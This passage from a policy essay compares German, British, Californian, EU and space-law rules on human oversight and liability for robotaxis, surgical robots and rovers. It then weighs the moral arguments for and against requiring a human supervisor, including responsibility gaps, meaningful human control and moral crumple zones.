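Under the German statute, a car that reaches its limits first puts itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and supplies the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor chooses one that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, the minimal risk condition. The German definition of that condition is stricter than SAE's, because the car must stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights.

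This is a sensible sequence, but it has had little use outside trials. On 27 April 2026 the German licensing authority told the parliament's researchers that no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observed in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the act places its duties mainly on vehicle keepers and that a private owner could hardly fulfil them. In practice, the keeper will usually be a company.

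The UK act requires a licensed operator for journeys without a user-in-charge. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The act leaves details such as staffing to regulations.

California has the most specific rules for remote staff, and it treats remote assistants and remote drivers differently:

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid driving licence | Valid licence held for three years, plus a state permit |
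| Driving record | No requirement | Limits on violations, at-fault injury crashes and drink-driving convictions |
| Training | Tested and certified for each type of request | Tested and certified for each type of task |
| Fatigue | No requirement | The company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it |

California's definitions of the two roles follow SAE's standard. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed them after companies objected that its earlier wording did not match the industry's. The table covers testing, but California DMV's *Second Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, the department's last draft of the companion rules for commercial service, included the same requirements.

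The lighter treatment of assistants makes sense only where the car can check their advice. Fatigue can affect their answers too. The rule also does not specify where a licence must be issued, so a Philippine one appears to be enough.

Companies must tell the department how they decide the number of agents on duty and report their average and maximum delays. The rules set no minimum number of agents, no maximum delay, and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. But remote staff who understand the car's situation must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one such response took almost an hour. Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet.

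California also no longer requires companies to report every time a test driver switches off the automated driving. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a system failure, because the department concluded that the old counts, which included precautionary takeovers, were a poor measure of safety. The change is reasonable, since a cautious test driver made a company look worse under the old rule. But the new reports depend on the company's judgement of what counts as a failure.

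No equivalent federal rules exist. On 31 March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published its findings and announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for remote agents' location, qualifications and delays, and to require regular reports. The bill would cover several points that California leaves open. In September, the city transport officials' association, NACTO, took the matter to the federal regulator, NHTSA. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) recommends that NHTSA state what it expects of remote assistance.

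### A person who can stop the machine

In Germany, both the technical supervisor and the passengers must be able to deactivate the automated driving at any time, after which the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. California requires that remote assistants and remote drivers be able to stop the car in its current path and keep it there. That ability would help the police deal with a robotaxi that is behaving erratically, but it would seldom prevent a crash, because remote agents usually look at a car only after it has sent a request for help.

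In June 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to end the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances, and that cars with manual controls would keep their pedals. The change would help Tesla, which plans a robotaxi without traditional controls.

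Removing the pedal probably makes a robotaxi only slightly less safe, since a passenger in the back could not reach it anyway. But a stopping-distance test shows only that the car can stop on command, not that it will recognise a school bus and give itself the command. NHTSA plans separate rules to test how the car behaves. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, described these as tests of "behavioral competencies" and hoped to finalise them before the presidential term ends in January 2029. The Department of Transportation also published a national strategy in September, but *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) points out that it changes no regulations. Cars without pedals could therefore be legal for several years before there is any federal test of how they behave in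 traffic.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems and has five paragraphs. The right-hand column below gives examples of what each paragraph might mean for a surgical robot.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Possible meaning for a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A screen shows the robot's next movement |
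| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | The design allows for a surgeon who looks away |
| 3 | Oversight matches the risk, the autonomy and the setting; the maker builds it in, specifies it for the user to carry out, or both | The maker limits the robot's speed and tells the hospital who must be present |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for anomalies | The surgeon knows which tissues the robot cannot recognise |
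| 4(b) | Overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Training includes cases in which the robot is wrong |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The surgeon knows what a confidence score means |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon can reject the plan and operate by hand |
| 4(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and it halts in a safe state | The cutter stops, but a clamp on a vessel stays closed |
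| 5 | Two people confirm each match made by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions | Does not apply |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a system to make human oversight possible. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each action the system takes.

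Paragraph 4(b) is the weakest of these safeguards. It requires makers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do, as the test-track crashes described earlier suggest. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 could justify asking makers how often overseers catch real errors, but the article sets no test for this.

Whether Article 14 applies to a machine depends on two lists of product laws in the act's first annex. Medical device law is in section A. An AI system that is a medical device, or part of one, counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale, which covers most surgical robots. The system must also meet the act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A learned system like SRT-H would meet that definition if someone sold it in Europe, but a robot that mills bone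 along a surgeon's plan might not.

Cars are in section B, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The act only obliges the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 2(2) exempts section B products from the act's documentation duties, although the German parliament's researchers, citing a legal journal, write that the act imposes strict documentation duties on makers of driving systems. AI that helps manage road traffic, such as software controlling traffic lights, can be high-risk under a different annex.

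The EU postponed these obligations in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by section A. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so makers of medical robots have a year longer than under the earlier date of 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to section B, which would mean Article 14 no longer applied directly to surgical robots.

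### A state or company that must answer

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space. The activities of private bodies also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

The duty of "continuing supervision" applies to the activity as a whole, so an official need not watch a rover drive. The treaty lets each state choose how to fulfil this duty, for example by licensing a company, setting conditions, requiring reports and withdrawing the licence if the company breaks the rules. The treaty predates onboard autonomy like Perseverance's and does not distinguish between a spacecraft that a person steers and one that steers itself. If it required a human decision for every manoeuvre, it would prohibit Mars rovers from avoiding rocks on their own.

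Perseverance belongs to a government agency, so the United States is directly responsible for it and does not have to authorise it. A private rover on the Moon would need authorisation, and national law may not provide a clear way to get it. US agencies license launches, radio use and imaging of the Earth, but the country has long lacked an agency with clear authority over what a private rover does after landing.

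Compensation is also uncertain. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state whose rover damages another country's equipment on the Moon pays only if the damage was the fault of the state or of people for whom it is responsible. If software chose the rover's path, a claimant would probably have to find the fault in an earlier human decision, such as inadequate testing or a badly chosen limit. No court or tribunal has settled the question.

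Road laws, too, increasingly make a named company responsible. The UK act requires an "authorised self-driving entity" to answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. In California, police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state can also restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These powers give companies a reason to correct patterns of error that no individual agent could see.

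### Who is liable for a remote agent's wrong answer?

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus and sends a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals are active. The agent wrongly answers no, as happened in Austin, but this time the car hits a child. One company built the driving system, owns the car and employs the agent.

**In the United States**, state law would govern the claim. In California, the child's family could sue the company on three grounds. First, as the agent's employer, the company is normally liable for the agent's negligence at work. Second, the company itself may have been negligent, for instance by training agents badly or rewarding them for speed. Third, the car's design may have been defective, because the car left a safe position on one person's word. The family would have to prove negligence or a defect, and most of the evidence would be in the company's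 logs.

Courts have yet to settle how careful a remote agent must be. A court might ask what a reasonable agent would have concluded from the pictures on the screen. If the pictures were too poor to support any conclusion, the fault may lie with whoever designed the system. How far product liability law covers software is also unsettled. If a contractor employed the agent, which California permits, the companies might dispute which was responsible.

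**In Great Britain**, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would make the car's insurer pay if an authorised vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. The family would not have to prove anyone's fault. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident, so the agent's mistake would probably not defeat the claim. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the operator, the self-driving entity or anyone else at fault.

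One possible dispute is whether the car was driving itself. Under the 2024 act, a vehicle does not travel autonomously while a person monitors it with a view to immediate intervention. An agent who only answers questions is probably not monitoring the car in this sense, but one who watches it closely with a finger on a stop button might be. If the operator and the self-driving entity were separate companies, they might also dispute how to share the cost. No court can settle either dispute under the main scheme until the scheme starts.

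**In Germany**, the car's keeper is liable whether or not anyone was at fault, and a software error is not normally an excuse. The family could claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the law doubles the usual limit on compensation for personal injury to €10 million. The technical supervisor would be personally liable only if the family proved at least negligence, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault.

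The manufacturer might be liable as well. German law requires the car to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, so a car that acted on the wrong answer and hit a child may have been defective. The manufacturer could reply that nobody was in danger when the car set off. The statute describes a supervisor who approves manoeuvres, and courts would have to decide how it applies to one who answers a factual question.

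| | California | Great Britain, once the main scheme applies | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who probably pays the family | The company or its insurer | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer |
| What the family must prove | Negligence or a defect | That the car at least partly caused the injury | That the car's operation caused the injury |
| The agent's own liability | For negligence | For negligence | For negligence |
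| Main open question | How careful a remote agent must be | Whether a closely watched car drives itself | How insurers can recover money from manufacturers |

German insurers find it hard to prove a software fault, partly because they have limited access to the data, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A new EU directive should help by explicitly treating software as a product and easing the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

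Prosecutors could still charge the agent but not the company. After the Tempe crash, they charged the operator but found no basis for charging Uber. A conviction would be harder to obtain against a remote agent, who is further from the event and does not control the car, but a prosecutor could argue that a grossly careless answer caused the injury.

The British and German rules make it easier for injured people to get compensation, but they let an insurer pay without anyone establishing whether the agent, the screen or the software was to blame. Unless the insurer pursues the manufacturer or a regulator investigates, the company may be the only one that finds out.

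## Moral arguments for and against requiring a human

An insurer can compensate an injured child's family without anyone establishing who was to blame. Many people would still feel that something was missing and that a person should have been in charge. They may mean that a human would have made the outcome safer, or that a human should decide even when that is no safer.

Suppose a surgical robot harms 1 patient in 500 whether or not a surgeon approves its plan. Anyone who wanted the surgeon only for safety should then be willing to drop the approval requirement. Keeping it requires another reason, and people who offer one should say how much extra harm it could justify.

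### Why a human might have to decide

One such reason comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, attribute to Wagner and the Holy See the view that letting a machine control a person's life or death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine. One way to spell this out is:

1. A decision that may kill someone should come from a being that understands what a death means.
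2. Machines do not understand this.
3. Therefore, a person should make the decision.

This argument applies better to a weapon that selects a target than to a car, which rarely has to choose a victim. It may also rule out too much. Automatic emergency braking makes decisions that can affect who lives, yet few people object to it, because humans chose its purpose in advance.

Lin (2016) argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that some driving decisions go beyond applying the law and plotting a safe path. They seem to require a sense of ethics, which is notoriously hard to turn into an algorithm. In one example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet would probably do less harm, but it would penalise the more careful rider. Everyday choices also involve values, such as how long to hold up traffic to give a cyclist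 more room.

Lin's argument shows that somebody's values will shape how the car drives, but not that a person has to choose at the moment of danger. A driver with half a second would act on reflex, and a remote agent would not see the scene in time, while engineers and legislators can think about such choices for months. Lin advises companies in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI* to be transparent about how they program these choices and ready to defend them.

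### The responsibility gap

A different argument concerns what happens after the harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions, written or understood, tell the user what to expect and so give them control. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

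1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning while in use.
3. Therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that such a machine causes.

In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover photographs the ground it crosses and records how difficult each stretch was, to avoid similar ground later. It then falls into a hole. The operator was not steering, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gained on Mars.

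This supports requiring a human only if somebody ought to be responsible for every serious harm and a supervisor would have enough control to be that person. Matthias accepts neither premise in general. If a technician steering from Earth loses a rover because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society should bear the cost. Matthias also considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the purpose of the program, which exists because no expert is available.

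Critics can also attack the original argument. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a company can be held responsible for choosing to release a machine it cannot predict. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the maker of a self-learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. The second premise is also weaker for machines that learn only before release, because the company can test each version, though not in every situation the machine will meet.

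After an accident, a firm can explain what happened, pay compensation and correct the design even if none of its employees deserves blame, and that is most of what the public needs. It may not satisfy a bereaved family who want a particular person to feel guilty, but appointing someone for that purpose would be unfair.

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges pessimists to specify when responsibility gaps occur and why they would be bad. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split into two, one about knowledge and one about control. The distinction is useful in practice because better logs and independent investigations may help when nobody can find out who was responsible, but somebody has to redesign the job if the person with the duty lacked the control to fulfil it.

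### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap by setting conditions for the design of the whole system, including the people in it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the weapons debate, where campaigners worried about operators who press a button whenever a light comes on and so control very little despite being in the loop.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, reliably enough that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The reasons need not be the operator's. For example,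 a driverless car should follow a public authority's traffic rules, whatever its passenger would prefer.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because each group lacks one of the two kinds of understanding.

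Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A car that cannot cope with cyclists could satisfy the tracking condition if it drove only on roads closed to them. The conditions also do not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

### Testing the conditions on a remote agent

The agent in Austin answered only whether the car had encountered a school bus with active signals. We can test for tracking by asking what the car would have done if the facts had been different. If the signals had been off, the agent would have been correct to answer "No", and the car would have driven past the bus. The car did the same with the signals on because the agent wrongly answered "No", so on that occasion the car and agent together did not track whether the signals were on. A single failure does not settle whether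 they track this reliably enough, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold. Judging their reliability would require the agents' error rate, which Waymo has not published.

A yes-or-no question can also exclude relevant reasons. Suppose the signals are off but the agent notices a child about to run out from behind the bus. The truthful answer is "No", and the car may then set off. If the agent has no other way to intervene, they cannot keep the car still for the child's sake, and the system depends on the car's own sensors to detect the child.

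| Person | Understands what the car will do with the answer? | Accepts responsibility for the result? | Meets the tracing condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who knows only the question | No | Perhaps | No |
| Agent trained in how the car uses answers | Yes | Yes, if the company makes this clear | Yes |
| Engineer who assumes that the agent is responsible | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer who answers for how the car uses replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

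If a company has only the people in the first and third rows, nobody meets the tracing condition, even though a human answered the question. A company with the engineer in the last row could meet it without any agent. The condition requires a person who understands the system and takes responsibility for it, whether or not that person is on duty.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine performs. The paper quotes a US delegation to weapons talks, which argued that an operator who reflexively approves strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment", while automation can itself put human judgement into effect. The Austin agent had to interpret an image, which takes more judgement than approving by reflex, but that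 difference shrinks the more a company rewards fast answers.

### What a surgeon would have to control

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to the levels of surgical autonomy described earlier. At Level 0, the surgeon directs every movement, so control is part of the design. At Level 1, the robot may resist a movement the surgeon intends, for instance at a virtual wall, so the surgeon needs enough time and information to decide whether to override it. If the robot learned where to put the wall, the surgeon should check its position more often.

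At Level 2, the surgeon supervises a task without touching the controls. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that this takes more vigilance in soft tissue than in bone, because the scene changes less predictably. At Level 3, the surgeon has to understand why the robot proposes a strategy and how it compares with the alternatives, because approving a plan without understanding it gives the surgeon little control.

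These duties can conflict with the patient's interests, and *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) describes two possible cases. Robots might let less experienced surgeons join tiny blood vessels, which few surgeons can do by hand, but perhaps only those few could supervise the robot properly. A strict rule on supervision would then withhold the operation from the patients whom automation was meant to reach. In an emergency such as severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. For such emergencies, the paper proposes a new level of autonomy, which no robot yet has, in which the robot would carry out a limited task that the surgeon could not block.

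### Consent

Patients have a say in this too. The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Patients are entitled to decide which surgical risks to accept.
2. Who can stop the robot, and how, may affect that decision, especially while there are few reliable statistics on the robot's behaviour.
3. Therefore, the surgical team should tell patients about the surgeon's powers to override the robot.

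Ficuciello and colleagues add that if the surgeon cannot answer a patient's questions about the robot, an engineer should. This supports disclosure, but it does not establish that a human must be in control. A well-informed patient might prefer a robot working alone if it had the better record. To justify a ban, one would have to show that patients cannot understand the choice well enough to consent, or that they would be pressured to accept the cheaper option.

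Consent is harder to obtain on a road, because pedestrians have not agreed to share the street with a robotaxi, even if its passenger has agreed to the ride. Even a driver's consent may be poorly informed. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that people use partly automated cars without formal training in supervising them or a real understanding of their limits, and that names such as "Autopilot" can mislead them.

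### Moral crumple zones

Putting a human in charge can also be unfair to that human. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, despite having had only limited control.

Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type, but not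 yet on this aircraft.

News reports focused on the pilots. Elish argues that certification encouraged this, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under that standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed when a handover goes badly. A traffic law that makes a driver responsible as soon as a handover period ends could have the same effect.

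Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that something was wrong. The public also heard about the accidents only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident.

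The idea is compatible with operators being partly to blame. Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to the accidents, and that automation has made flying much safer. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She was watching a television show and probably had time to act, but she was not responsible for software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

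Requiring a human supervisor can protect the public from accidents and the manufacturer from blame. Suppose a car's software makes 100 errors a year that would each cause an accident if uncorrected. A supervisor has time to correct 60 of them but corrects only 50, so the requirement prevents 50 accidents. Of the other 50, better supervision could have prevented 10, and only the manufacturer could have prevented 40. If the supervisor takes the blame for all 50, the manufacturer has little reason to fix the 40 errors that no supervisor could have corrected in time.

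Requiring a human supervisor mainly protects the public if supervisors have the time, information and authority to change the outcome and somebody measures how often they do, but it mainly protects the manufacturer if the supervisors' main function is simply to be present. Supervisors can also protect a manufacturer by doing their job well. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 26 safety drivers, who made up for faulty software by braking early or taking over before it could fail. Unless the company records and studies these interventions, regulators and even its own engineers may not notice the faults.

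### If the machine alone would cause fewer deaths

The strongest objection to requiring a human is that more people may die. If a machine alone would cause fewer deaths, those who insist on a human have to justify the requirement to the people who would die because of it.

As an example with invented figures, suppose cars in one country travel 500 billion km a year. Human drivers cause 6 deaths per billion km. Automated cars cause 2 with a supervisor and 1.5 without one, because supervisors sometimes intervene wrongly. Supervisors are also expensive, so requiring them limits automated cars to a fifth of all driving. Without the requirement, automated cars would do three-fifths of it.

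| | Supervisor required | No supervisor required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | 100 billion km | 300 billion km |
| Deaths caused by automated cars | 200 | 450 |
| Deaths caused by human drivers | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Total deaths | 2,600 | 1,650 |

The requirement causes 950 additional deaths a year. Only 50 of these result from supervisors making the automated cars less safe, and the other 900 occur because people continue to drive themselves. Even if supervisors made the cars safer, with 1 death per billion km, the total would be 2,500, still 850 more than without the requirement. So requiring a human can increase total deaths even if the human makes each automated trip safer. The increase depends on how much the requirement slows the spread of automated cars, which may be very little if one remote agent can cover dozens of them.

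**Uncertainty about rare events.** Nobody would know in advance that unsupervised cars caused 1.5 deaths per billion km. Even if we knew that supervised cars caused exactly 2, we would need about 22 billion km of unsupervised driving for an even chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that unsupervised cars were safer. That is about 50 times the distance in Waymo's latest comparison. Showing that they were safer than human drivers, at 6 deaths per billion km, would take much less driving.

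Ordinary crash data could also miss a disaster that affects the whole fleet. Suppose each year there is a 5 percent chance of a faulty update that kills 20,000 people. This adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, enough to cancel the benefit, yet there would be a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without such an update. This risk justifies caution, but it supports requiring a human only if the human could stop the disaster. A driver in every car might prevent many of the deaths, but a small remote team would probably be overwhelmed, and it would be safer to install each update on a few cars first.

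Total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. If deaths fell by 950 overall but pedestrian deaths rose by 100, people who never chose to use the cars would be put at greater risk for the benefit of those who did. Lin, quoted by Stanford CIS, suggests that whoever introduces a new risk should perhaps bear the brunt of it, and that a car might reasonably put a cyclist's safety above its occupants'. This is a good argument for setting separate safety targets for pedestrians and cyclists. A human supervisor would help only if they were particularly good at preventing pedestrian and cyclist deaths. Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians who never agreed to them, so continuing to rely on human drivers is not neutral either.

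A company should not expose the public to a deadly risk just because it calculates that the benefits are larger. The people exposed should have some say, usually through a legislature or regulator that they can hold to account. Matthias describes society as a whole deciding to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. This argument supports a public decision about whether to require a human, and that decision could go either way. A legislature might keep the requirement for a time because people would otherwise reject the technology altogether, and more people could die in the long run. It should still give the public an estimate of how many people will die because of the requirement, and a date for reconsidering it.
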